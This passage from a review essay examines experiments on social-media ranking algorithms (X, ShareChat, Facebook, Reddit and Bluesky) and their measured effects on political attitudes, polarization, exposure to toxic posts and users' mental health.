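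X showed accounts that followed nobody more tweets from right-leaning authors than from left-leaning ones. Among the 20 authors it recommended most to these accounts, right-leaning ones received 30% of the exposure and left-leaning ones 13%. Among the top 100, the figures were 31% and 21%. These tweets come from accounts the user doesn't follow, so a chronological feed of followed accounts can't serve as a baseline. The gap could therefore reflect which authors were popular and active on X that autumn, as well as any tendency of the ranker to favor the right.

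Left-leaning and right-leaning accounts mostly saw recommendations from their own side. Ye and colleagues measured what they call amplification by comparing these feeds with the ranked feeds of the balanced accounts, so their figures show how much X personalizes its recommendations, not the effect of ranking compared with no ranking. The partisan accounts also followed 14 others each, while the French volunteers followed 682 on average. *Auditing the audits* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2024) used a simulated platform to study how the number of followed accounts and session length affect the results of such audits.

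Findings on misinformation are mixed. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) cites a 2024 observational study by Corsi as evidence that Twitter amplified low-credibility content. But according to Ye and colleagues, *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), an audit of news in the two kinds of feed, found that ranking selected better and less one-sided news sources. Both findings can be true if ranking helps a few false stories spread widely while choosing good sources for most users.

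X has kept changing its ranker. In July 2026, it fixed a fault that may have filled feeds with posts from accounts users didn't follow, according to MediaPost's *X: Fixed Coding Glitch May Make App Less Of A 'Battleground'* (2026). A study of 715 X users, published that August, found that the clash between users' feeds and their values was worse for Democrats, Bonk (2026) reports in *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*. But Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said that X had since cut rage-bait recommendations by a factor of ten, according to 凤凰网's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容* (2026). His claim is not the result of an audit, but if it is correct, the study's figures would be a poor guide to X's current feed.

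### Does amplification show harm?

An amplification above 0% shows that ranking selected some posts over others, which is what ranking is for. If a health agency's warnings reached twice as many people in ranked feeds as in chronological ones during an epidemic, their amplification would be 100%, and few people would object. Chowdhury similarly said that amplification is "not problematic by default". The right's advantage would be unfair if the ranker favored politicians for being conservative, but perhaps not if conservatives wrote tweets that more people wanted to read. And if people saw the tweets only because others were mocking them, the extra reach may not have helped the politicians.

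To show harm, researchers need to measure something besides reach. Milli and colleagues asked users which tweets they wanted to see, and an experiment described in Bocconi University's *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?* measured changes in political opinions. Huszár's team originally planned to study abusive content and misinformation as well, which would have come closer to measuring harm, but prioritized party politics because better outside data were available.

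Every amplification figure also depends on what researchers choose as normal exposure. *The Myth of the Algorithm*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines amplification as extra reach relative to "some other neutral baseline", but a chronological feed isn't neutral, because it favors people who post often. Among the accounts the French volunteers followed, the most active tenth wrote more than half of the tweets. Ranking reduced the share of accounts that posted more than ten times a day by about 22%. If one party's politicians post more often than the other's, a rule that limits repeated tweets by one author will appear to favor the party that posts less.

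Past ranking can also shape the baseline. Suppose 20% of the tweets from accounts a new user follows are partisan. Over several years, the user follows more partisan accounts that the ranked feed introduced, and the share rises to 30%. If the ranked feed is now 36% partisan, an audit that compares it with the user's chronological feed will measure amplification of 20% (36/30), although the partisan share is 80% higher than when the user joined (36/20). Most outside audits of real users have this problem.

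Twitter's holdout group largely avoids it, because its members never had a ranked timeline. But they still received recommendations of accounts to follow, as well as personalized search results and notifications. The effect of the account recommendations isn't obvious. In *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* (2024), Efstratiou and colleagues report an audit with 20 artificial accounts in matched pairs. One account in each pair used Twitter's recommendations to find accounts to follow, and the other ignored them. The researchers found that the accounts that ignored the recommendations ended up with more politically uniform networks.

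## Switching ranking on and off at X and ShareChat

People can find accounts to follow through a ranked feed, and they keep seeing posts from those accounts after the ranking is turned off. The 2020 experiment with chronological feeds, which found no detectable effect on attitudes, tested only turning ranking off. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both turning it on and turning it off.

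### A switch in each direction

In 2023 X let users choose between a ranked feed ("For you") and a chronological one ("Following"), so the researchers could run an experiment without X's cooperation by paying people to use one or the other. The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. At the start, 76% of them used the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one.

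Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks between July and September, so about half of each starting group had to switch. Participants earned $2.50 for using their assigned feed and returning for a second survey. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 4,965 completed the second. The researchers compared people who switched with people who started on the same feed and stayed there.

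A browser extension that some participants installed showed that 89% of them were on their assigned feed, and 85% of the full sample said they had used theirs always or most of the time. The main estimates compare people by assigned feed, which preserves the randomization but slightly dilutes the effects. Adjusting for self-reported compliance gave similar results.

The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals for switching on. None of the effects of switching off is significant.

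| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | +0.01 |
| Index of all policy and news attitudes | +0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | +0.02 |
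| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

An effect of 0.12 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the sample to about the 55th percentile. Bocconi University calls shifts of roughly this size "small but meaningful".

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the result being significant in one group and not the other, though it can easily produce that pattern. Three times as many people started on the ranked feed, so the estimate for switching ranking off is the more precise of the two. Its published P value implies a 95% interval of about −0.03 to 0.06 for the attitude index, which excludes a move of 0.12 back toward liberal positions.

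The null result on polarization is also precise, but it covers only 3,337 participants, close to the number who identified as Democrats or Republicans. Independents were apparently left out because they had no party of their own for calculating a gap. Their exclusion matters because attitudes changed among Republicans and Independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved. Gauthier and colleagues warn that their sample is too small to compare such subgroups reliably.

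The raw percentages show the asymmetry in another way:

| Outcome | Chronological throughout | Chronological, then ranked | Ranked throughout | Ranked, then chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of policy priorities in common with Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
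| Follows conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

The people who never used the ranked feed during the study differ from the other three groups, which look much alike. We would expect this if ranking had a lasting effect. It would also mean that seven weeks of ranking had about as much effect as the much longer exposure of many regular users, which is somewhat surprising.

### What the ranker showed, and whom people followed

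The browser extension saved the first 100 posts in each of a participant's two feeds. It ran on 784 participants' computers after the first survey and 599 after the second. The researchers labeled the posts with Llama 3, a language model, and compared its labels with human judgments.

| Posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Average likes | 2,781 | 13,212 |
| Average comments | 145 | 722 |
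| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Even the ranked feed had almost twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones, in a sample with more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. The largest change was in news outlets, whose share fell by more than half. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán argues that more radical voices fill the space that traditional media lose. Because the experiment changed both at once, people's views may have shifted because they saw fewer news reports, more conservative posts, or both.

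Users who saw more conservative content did not always change their views. Conservative posts rose from 5.4% to 9.3% of the political posts in Democrats' feeds, but only from 52.4% to 54.2% in the feeds of Republicans and Independents. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the second group was easier to persuade because it was already sympathetic.

The researchers collected the public following lists of 2,387 participants who had shared their usernames. People who switched to the ranked feed followed more conservative accounts (by 0.17 standard deviations) and more conservative activists (by 0.18) than those who stayed on the chronological feed. They didn't follow more liberal accounts or news outlets. People who switched ranking off kept following much the same kinds of accounts as before.

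The best evidence for the mechanism comes from the chronological feeds of people who had spent seven weeks with the ranked feed. The ranker doesn't choose what appears in a chronological feed, so any lasting difference has to come from the accounts people follow. Posts by conservative accounts made up about 24% of these feeds, compared with about 15% for people who had stayed chronological, a difference of 9 percentage points (2.6 to 15.5). No such difference existed before the experiment. But the estimate is based on few people, perhaps 150 if both starting groups were equally willing to run the extension.

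If a user in this position now turns ranking off, their chronological feed is 24% conservative, compared with 15% before they ever tried ranking. A study that began at this point could find that turning ranking off changed nobody's opinions, even if ranking had changed them earlier. Gauthier and colleagues offer this as an explanation for the null results on Facebook and Instagram, where participants had built up their networks under ranked feeds.

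The researchers inferred that the effects persist by comparing people who had started on different feeds. They never switched ranking on and then off again for the same people, so the design doesn't quite support Nature Asia's summary that the effects endure after users stop seeing a curated feed.

The newly followed accounts may also be too small a change to explain everything. Switching ranking on raised the share of people who followed conservative accounts by 3.7 percentage points, but it raised anti-Zelensky sentiment by 7.4. Both figures have wide margins of error, and some people who already followed conservatives may have added more. Opinions, such as distrust of a politician, can also last without daily reminders from the feed.

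### Do people who choose a chronological feed react differently?

The experiment assigned feeds at random, but participants had chosen their starting feeds themselves. Suppose people who choose a chronological feed react strongly to a ranked one, while everyone else is unaffected by either. Switching ranking on would then change attitudes in the first group, and switching it off would change nothing in the second, even if ranking had no lasting effect.

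In the survey, chronological users were slightly older than the other group, used X more often, and were more likely to be white (82% versus 77%), to have a college degree (63% versus 56%) and to use X for hard news (73% versus 68%). Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other, and the asymmetry remained. They also used the survey answers to predict each person's starting feed. If background explained the asymmetry, the effects should have varied with this prediction, but they didn't vary significantly.

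These checks can't cover unmeasured traits. The researchers give the example of a desire for control, which could affect both the choice of feed and the response to it. The direction of any bias is unclear, since people who want control over what they read might be harder to persuade. Dropout is a smaller concern. People who had to switch feeds were slightly more likely to leave the study (22.7% against 20.9%), but the results held up when the researchers calculated how far selective dropout could have distorted them.

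If the rival explanation is right, ranking still changed the views of people who had previously avoided it, but that would not show that it had once done the same to the other three quarters of users. Researchers could settle which explanation is right by turning ranking on for people for seven weeks and then returning a random half of them to a chronological feed. Asking some of that half to unfollow the accounts they had started following during those weeks would also test the proposed mechanism.

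### Random posts on ShareChat

A far larger experiment in India removed personalized ranking on a platform where followed accounts hardly matter. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) calls the platform by the pseudonym TipTop. It is almost certainly ShareChat, since Kalra names ShareChat as a data source in slides for *Elections, Leader Identity and Hate Speech* and describes it in very similar terms. Most users look at a "trending" feed of text, images and videos and send posts they like to friends on WhatsApp.

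From 10 February 2023, about 2 million randomly chosen users received random posts, while a control group of 6 million kept the usual ranking, which aims to increase time spent. Users had agreed to such tests in the terms of service but didn't know they were in one. The experiment ran until the end of the year, but the paper mainly covers the first month. It analyzes 231,814 users who read in Hindi and had viewed at least 200 posts in December 2022.

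The posts weren't an even sample of everything on ShareChat. The ranker represents each user's tastes as a list of numbers and finds posts that match it. Kalra's treatment replaced this list with random numbers close to the average user's. The feed therefore no longer reflected the user's own habits, but posts that suit an average user probably still appeared more often.

Kalra measured toxicity with Perspective, a Google tool that estimates from 0 to 1 how likely a text is to make someone leave a discussion. Posts scoring above 0.2 counted as toxic. This threshold is low, but Kalra chose it by comparing scores with the judgments of Hindi readers. Most of the toxic political posts were anti-Muslim.

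The table separates the fifth of users whose feeds had been least toxic in December from the fifth whose feeds had been most toxic.

| Outcome over one month | All users | Least toxic fifth | Most toxic fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts viewed, personalized feed | 19 | 10 | 38 |
| Toxic posts viewed, random feed | 14 | 13 | About 19 |
| Change in all posts viewed | −14% | No fall | −23% |
| Change in toxic posts shared | −20% | No increase | −34% |

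Personalization had widened the gap between users in exposure to toxic posts. The most exposed fifth saw 3.8 times as many as the least exposed fifth under the usual ranking, but about 1.5 times as many when posts were random. Personalization had also raised average exposure, which is evidence against the strong form of the supply-and-demand explanation.

Part of the 27% fall in toxic viewing came from people using ShareChat less. Time spent fell by 35%, or about two and a half hours a month, and people viewed 14% fewer posts of all kinds. The toxic share of what they saw must therefore have fallen by about 15% (0.73/0.86 = 0.85), so viewing fewer posts and seeing a smaller share of toxic ones contributed about equally. *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour* (Kalra, 2026) puts more emphasis on reduced use by people with a strong interest in toxic posts. In a survey, these users reported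 spending more time on other platforms, where they may have found similar material.

A feed can be less toxic without such a large loss of use. Northwestern University (2026) reports that limiting the influence of extreme users in a Bluesky feed reduced exposure to toxic posts without making people enjoy the platform less.

### How much users wanted toxic posts

Kalra concludes that demand for toxic posts is strong and hard to change, and thinks users sought out toxic posts that the feed no longer showed them. Toxic sharing fell by less than toxic viewing, and the chance that a user would share a toxic post after seeing one rose by 18%. The totals alone imply a rise of about 10% (0.80/0.73 = 1.10). The higher figure may come from averaging over individual users.

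They did little of this through search. Users with random feeds searched more often, but posts found through search made up only 0.01% of views and 0.004% of shares. The higher sharing rate may have simpler explanations. A person who likes to send a few political posts to a WhatsApp group each week may send a larger fraction of the ones they see when they see fewer. The random feed also showed people different toxic posts, which possibly had wider appeal.

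Kalra also estimates a model in which the toxic proportion of what people share depends on their feed and their own taste:

**toxic proportion of shares = (toxic proportion of feed)^θ × (user's taste)^(1 − θ)**

If θ is 1, people simply imitate their feed, and if it is 0, the feed has no influence. Kalra's estimate is 0.16. For a user whose own taste is for 10% toxic content, cutting the toxic proportion of the feed from 10% to 5% would lower the toxic proportion of their shares to only about 9%.

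However, the model assumes that people's tastes are fixed and implies that, before the experiment, ShareChat's ranker matched them exactly. If the ranker had been showing people more hostility than they wanted, the model would count the excess as part of their taste. The model therefore can't test the metric explanation.

Other evidence suggests that behavior is easier to change. In *Toxic content and user engagement on social media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. People used the platforms less, as on ShareChat, but what they wrote also became less toxic. A separate survey experiment suggested that toxic posts arouse curiosity, and that engagement and users' welfare don't always go together. Kalra treats the fall in use on ShareChat as a sign that people value personalization.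 In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, by contrast, people may use a feed less because it has stopped exploiting their impulses. Kalra's registration of the trial, *Algorithmic Drivers of Behavior on Social Media* (2023), listed well-being among the planned outcomes, but the 2025 paper doesn't report it.

Kalra's surveys of more than 8,000 users found no difference in political attitudes after the experiment. They could rule out effects of 5 percentage points or more, which is not quite precise enough for a comparison with X, where switching ranking on changed several answers by about 5 points. Like the Meta experiment, Kalra's took ranking away from people who were used to it. But ShareChat users rarely follow one another, so lasting changes in followed accounts can't explain this null result. Either attitudes persist for some other reason, or personalization had little effect on them in the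 first place.

### What "the algorithm" includes

When people on X switched to the ranked feed, they saw posts chosen by predicted engagement and posts from accounts they didn't follow, along with the effects of any other rules X applied. Gauthier and colleagues measured the combined effect, so they can't say how much came from the engagement metric, the strength of the optimization, or choices by X's owner unrelated to engagement.

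Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, thinks the political shift was a by-product of engagement. In his view, the ranker promotes whatever holds attention, which in the United States in 2023 was more conservative content. Twitter's ranker already favored the mainstream right in most of the countries studied in 2020, before Musk bought the company, so the pattern can be explained without a politically motivated owner. Posts in the ranked feed also had many likes and comments, which fits this explanation but is weak evidence for it, because the ranker shows posts to more people and so brings them more likes.

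Petrova writes in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (2026) that the mismatch between users' values and their feeds may come from people arguing with posts they dislike. Ziv Epstein, one of the researchers behind that study, told reporters that the ranker learns from these rare but intense interactions, according to 凤凰网. Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, seemed to concede part of this in July 2026. Qué!'s *X admite que su algoritmo roto premia el conflicto* (2026) reports that he admitted the algorithm had prioritized conflict between strangers and promised that posts would mainly reach people who follow each other.

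These reports make the metric explanation more plausible for X in 2026, but the ranker may have worked differently in 2023. Angry replies could explain why Democrats' feeds became more conservative in the experiment, but they are a weaker explanation for the change in attitudes. That change occurred among Republicans and Independents, whose feeds contained more activists from their own side.

ShareChat's ranker had a simpler objective, to increase time spent. But replacing ranked posts with random ones removed both that objective and the close fit to each user's habits, so this experiment can't separate the effects of the metric and the optimization either. Kalra also simulated partly random feeds. In those simulations, users with a taste for toxic posts cut their overall use enough to cause a large fall in toxic sharing only when at least 80% of the feed was random. A real experiment with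 several proportions of random posts would show how toxic viewing changes as personalization gets stronger.

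## Ranking the same posts by a different objective

Four teams have changed what a feed favors while still selecting posts. They ranked, moved or hid posts according to what users said they wanted, how hostile a post was, or how constructive it was. These studies come closer than studies of chronological or random feeds to changing the metric while ranking just as strongly.

### A feed built from users' own ratings

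In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the ranked and chronological feeds of 806 Twitter users and surveyed them about the first ten tweets in each. The survey showed the tweets from both feeds together in random order. Participants reported what the tweet's author seemed to feel, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also reported whether the author was hostile to the other side and whether the tweet changed their opinion of either side.

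Authors expressed more anger in the ranked feed's tweets than in the chronological feed's, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 in political tweets. The share of tweets with out-group animosity was 11.6% in the ranked feed and 8.5% in the chronological one. The ranked tweets gave readers a lower opinion of the other side (by 0.17 standard deviations) and a slightly higher opinion of their own (by 0.08). The results were similar when GPT-4, a language model, rather than the participants, labeled the tweets' emotions and politics, so participants' biases are unlikely to have produced the pattern.

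People wanted the ranked feed's tweets slightly more overall (by 0.06) but its political tweets less (by 0.18). On a scale from −1 for "no" to 1 for "yes", the average rating of political tweets fell from 0.52 to 0.47, so the typical answer was still favorable. Even so, the result counts against the strong form of the supply-and-demand explanation, which implies that the ranker picks the political tweets people would choose themselves.

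Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the same tweets to see what users' own choices would produce. The first two feeds shared 2.35 tweets on average, so each person had rated about 18 different ones. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want more. This stated-preference feed consisted of the ten highest-scoring tweets, with ties broken at random. The researchers calculated its effects from the ratings people had already given, and nobody scrolled through the feed itself.

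The table shows how each feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations. It uses the full results that Milli and colleagues published with an earlier version of the paper. The "random ten" column is the midpoint between the ranked and chronological feeds, roughly what ten tweets drawn at random from the same pool would score, and is not from the study.

| Outcome | Ranked feed | Random ten | Stated preference | Stated preference, ties broken against animosity |
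|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed | +0.47 | +0.24 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Out-group animosity | +0.24 | +0.12 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Opinion of the other side | −0.17 | −0.09 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 | +0.06 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
| Wanting to see the tweets | +0.06 | +0.03 | +1.11 | +1.12 |

The stated-preference feed was less angry and less hostile than the ranked feed, and it made people happier. But about half of the posts it drew from came from the chronological feed, so almost any mixture of them would have been less hostile than the ranked feed. Selecting posts at random would have removed half of the ranked feed's extra animosity, and selecting them by users' stated preferences removed about another third. Selecting by stated preferences did no better than random selection at improving readers' opinion of the other side.

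The last column shows a variant in which the researchers broke ties in favor of tweets without out-group animosity. Users' ratings of this feed were necessarily just as high, because the rule only chooses between tweets with equal scores. The share of tweets with animosity fell to 5.4%, well below the share in the chronological feed. Users had evidently given many hostile tweets the same rating as harmless ones, so a ranker could drop the hostile ones without showing people anything they wanted less. However, a three-point scale produces many ties, and a finer one might have shown that users preferred some of the hostile tweets.

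### Why stated preferences may favor one's own side

The stated-preference feed was less hostile than the ranked feed mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less animosity toward the reader's own side. Animosity toward the other side stayed about the same. Suppose a Democrat's pool has three tweets that insult Republicans and three that insult Democrats. The reader enjoys the first three and argues in reply to the other three, so a ranker that counts replies shows all six. If the reader asks for only the first three, total animosity falls by half, but the number of insults to Republicans stays the same.

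Stated preferences are therefore a better guide to what users want than to what is good for other people. Milli and colleagues warn that ranking by stated preferences could reinforce users' existing beliefs. They also point out that their pool of tweets was small and that engagement ranking had chosen about half of it. Users might have welcomed civil tweets from the other side if the pool had contained more of them.

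*Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) found the opposite pattern for race and religion on Facebook. As Milli and colleagues summarize the results, ranking by engagement increased people's exposure to their own racial or religious group, while ranking by stated preference reduced it. Agan and colleagues argue that engagement is often fast and automatic, so an algorithm that learns from it also learns the biases in those quick reactions. People have time to correct those biases when they answer a survey. Milli and colleagues suggest that preferring one's own political side may be partly deliberate, in which case reflection would not remove it.

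The two studies also covered different platforms, where engagement may mean different things. A comment on Facebook often goes to a friend, while a reply on Twitter may go to an opponent. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), the full account of the survey of 715 X users, provides some evidence on this. Posts from the accounts that users followed mostly matched the users' values (an average correlation of 0.30), but the ranker tended to promote posts that didn't (−0.15).

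The researchers then compared people's values with the posts they responded to:

| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Likes and reposts were a fairly good guide to users' values, but replies were no guide. In the code Twitter released in 2023, the ranker weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Lowering that weight might bring the feed closer to users' values without any surveys, as the metric explanation implies. But the evidence on replies is limited, because the personal engagement data cover 961 actions by 149 people, and only 6.8% of engagement actions were replies, which would be about 65. Epstein and colleagues say their proposed mechanism still needs a causal test.

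### Moving hostile posts up or down

Milli and colleagues measured reactions to single tweets, which may not accumulate into a lasting change of attitude. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested whether reordering posts changes people's feelings over a week. *Science* published the study in 2025 under a different title.

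The experiment ran in July and August 2024 with 1,256 American X users who identified as Democrats or Republicans. A browser extension sent each new batch of posts in their feeds to a server, where a language model checked the political ones for eight kinds of content, including partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of the eight counted as hostile and made up about 10.6% of participants' feeds at the start.

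Piccardi and colleagues ran two experiments side by side, each with its own control group. In one, the extension moved all hostile posts so far down the feed that people would reach them only after a lot of scrolling. In the other, it inserted hostile posts that agreed with the participant's politics, taken from other participants' feeds. The feeds stayed unchanged for three days, and then the treatment ran for seven. Participants rated the other party on the feeling thermometer before and after the experiment, and sometimes answered a short question inside the feed.

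| Outcome | Hostile posts moved down (727 people) | Hostile posts added (529 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth toward the other party, afterwards | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth toward the other party, in the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger, in the feed (0 to 100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, in the feed (0 to 100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |

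The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The intervals for both later effects on warmth only just exclude zero, but chance is an unlikely explanation for both, because the effects came from separate experiments and went in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. Participants probably weren't trying to please the researchers, since 74% said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X. The effects on anger and sadness did not appear in the survey after the experiment, so those emotions may have passed quickly.

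Surprisingly, a 23% increase in exposure had about as much effect as a 91% decrease. If the effect were proportional to exposure, the increase would have cooled feelings by only about half a degree (2.11 × 23.1/91.2). The confidence interval includes that value, so the larger estimate may be partly due to chance. The inserted posts may also have had more effect than typical hostile posts because they always took the reader's side.

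Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement and inferred that any effect would be small, but their figures make that inference less certain. The share of posts people liked fell from 4.96% to 4.15% when hostile posts were moved down, and the share they reposted fell from 0.74% to 0.46%. Both shares rose when hostile posts were added. None of the four differences is statistically significant, but all are in the direction expected if hostile posts attract engagement, and a platform would not consider a 16% fall in likes small.

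This experiment shows that the hostility of posts in a feed can affect people's feelings toward the other party. It provides weaker evidence about whether ranking by engagement causes that hostility. In the participants' data, political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. An engagement ranker might therefore promote hostility as a side effect of promoting political posts. The treatment also resembles a strong integrity demotion more than a new objective, because X's own ranking still ordered all the other posts.

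### Five rankers on three platforms

The largest experiment of this kind began as a competition. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to submit new ranking algorithms, and expert judges helped choose three. The organizers added two of their own, both based on classifiers from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. A browser extension applied the algorithms to Facebook, X and Reddit at the same time.

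| Ranker | What it did to the feed |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Reordered posts and comments by the average of six qualities, such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, but subtracted points for insults, threats, fearmongering and similar qualities |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts, mainly with ones that contradict stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans |
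| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model thought both parties' supporters would value |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news sources of varied politics, up to 15% of the feed |

More than 250,000 people started a screening survey, but only about 17,000 installed the extension, and 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed a survey. The study ran from September 2024 to February 2025, but three of the rankers started only in October and the final survey took place in January. The attitude results therefore reflect roughly three to four months of altered feeds. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, though dropout did not differ noticeably between groups.

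In the combined results for all five rankers, an analysis the researchers had planned in advance, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, close to the 0.031 that Allcott and colleagues estimated for leaving Facebook for five weeks. The gap on the feeling thermometer shrank by about 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues compare this with a long-run rise of 0.6 points a year and conclude that the rankers undid about two and a half years of polarization. Allcott and colleagues quote a rise of 0.021 standard deviations a year, which would make the effect equal to a little over one year.

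Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes, which weakens the evidence for this effect. The estimate and its standard error (0.012) give a P value of about 0.02, so the result wouldn't be significant after a simple correction for the number of tests. The 1.5-point change in the thermometer gap is not significant at the 5% level even without that correction. All five rankers had estimates in the same direction, which is somewhat reassuring, but they shared one control group and so were not independent tests.

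The researchers also measured people's experiences on the platforms, such as whether they had recently learned something useful, made a meaningful connection or seen something bad for the world. These experiences worsened by 0.038 standard deviations, a result that would remain significant after the correction. The next table gives the results for each ranker, with time in minutes a day. Asterisks mark effects significant at the 5% level before any correction.

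| Ranker | Polarization (SD) | Experience (SD) | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

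Two rankers reduced polarization significantly, but the experiment was too small to show that they worked better than the other three. Adding news did not achieve its main purpose of improving people's knowledge of the news. It also made their experience worse, as did adding posts that challenged stereotypes. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's own summary, suggests that news about the other side may be depressing, or that the rankers needed a round of user testing. Rewarding constructive qualities and subtracting points for toxic ones gave the best combination of results, with lower polarization and no clear loss in reported experience.

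In the paper's headline results, time use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. The paper presents these as results for all five rankers, but they almost exactly match its separate figures for the two bridging rankers combined. A simple average of the five gives changes of −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X. The directions are the same, but the rise on X is less than half as large.

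Participants averaged only about three minutes a day on X on their computers, so even a small change in time is proportionally large. The two bridging rankers increased that time by roughly 11%. They also increased likes, shares and similar actions, so people weren't just scrolling longer to find something interesting. The team says it doesn't know why X differed from the other platforms. X may not have been trying very hard to maximize time. In its 2026 code, each predicted second of viewing had a tiny weight, and the same may have been true in 2024. If a platform's ranking isn't the best possible for its own business, the platform can change its metric without losing users' time, which makes the metric explanation more useful in practice.

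Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 points with Piccardi and colleagues' 2.1, but the 2.1 measures only warmth toward the other party. Participants in the Challenge became a little warmer toward the other party and a little cooler toward their own, by similar amounts, so their change in warmth toward the other party alone was probably less than one point. The effect may have been smaller because they had less exposure to the experimental ranking. Piccardi and colleagues told participants to use X only in a web browser and recruited people whose feeds were at least 5% political. People in the Challenge could keep reading their ordinary feeds on their phones.

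The team attributes the contrast with Meta's null results in 2020 mostly to the different algorithms Meta tested, but sample size and precision could explain it just as well. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, which would be about 4 points on the Challenge's thermometer gap, where the standard deviation was 35 points. Meta's experiments could therefore have missed an effect as small as the one the team found.

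### When hiding toxic posts made people feel worse

A related experiment found a harm that measures of polarization would not capture. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, a University of Warwick working paper by Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), describes the experiment, which followed 664 people who used Facebook, X and Reddit on their computers. For six weeks, the treatment group used a browser extension that hid posts and comments scoring above 0.33 on Perspective, the toxicity classifier that Kalra used in India. Some people in the control group had a similar share of posts hidden at random, and the rest saw their normal feeds.

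Hiding toxic posts increased symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations. On standard questionnaires, anxiety rose by 0.7 points out of 21 and depression by 1.0 out of 27. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding random posts had no such effect, so the result can't be explained by people simply seeing fewer posts. Symptoms were still higher six weeks after the main survey. The effect was similar during the 2024 election campaign and outside it.

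The researchers' main explanation is loneliness, which rose by 0.34 standard deviations. Users can learn what people they know are arguing about even from a friend's rude post. The effect was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers, and it was close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where personal ties matter less. Most of the toxic political posts that the extension removed came from the user's own side, where that could be determined. People also thought less well of themselves compared with others, perhaps because they saw less bad behavior.

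This is a surprising result from a fairly small sample, and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge doesn't confirm it. The ranker that moved toxic posts down had no detectable effect on well-being, with a margin of error of about 0.05 standard deviations. The two findings may be compatible, because lowering a post's rank reduces exposure to it less than hiding it does, and the Challenge measured general well-being, not clinical symptoms. Leaving Facebook slightly improved people's mood in earlier experiments, so if toxic posts help some readers, other parts of the platform must do more harm.

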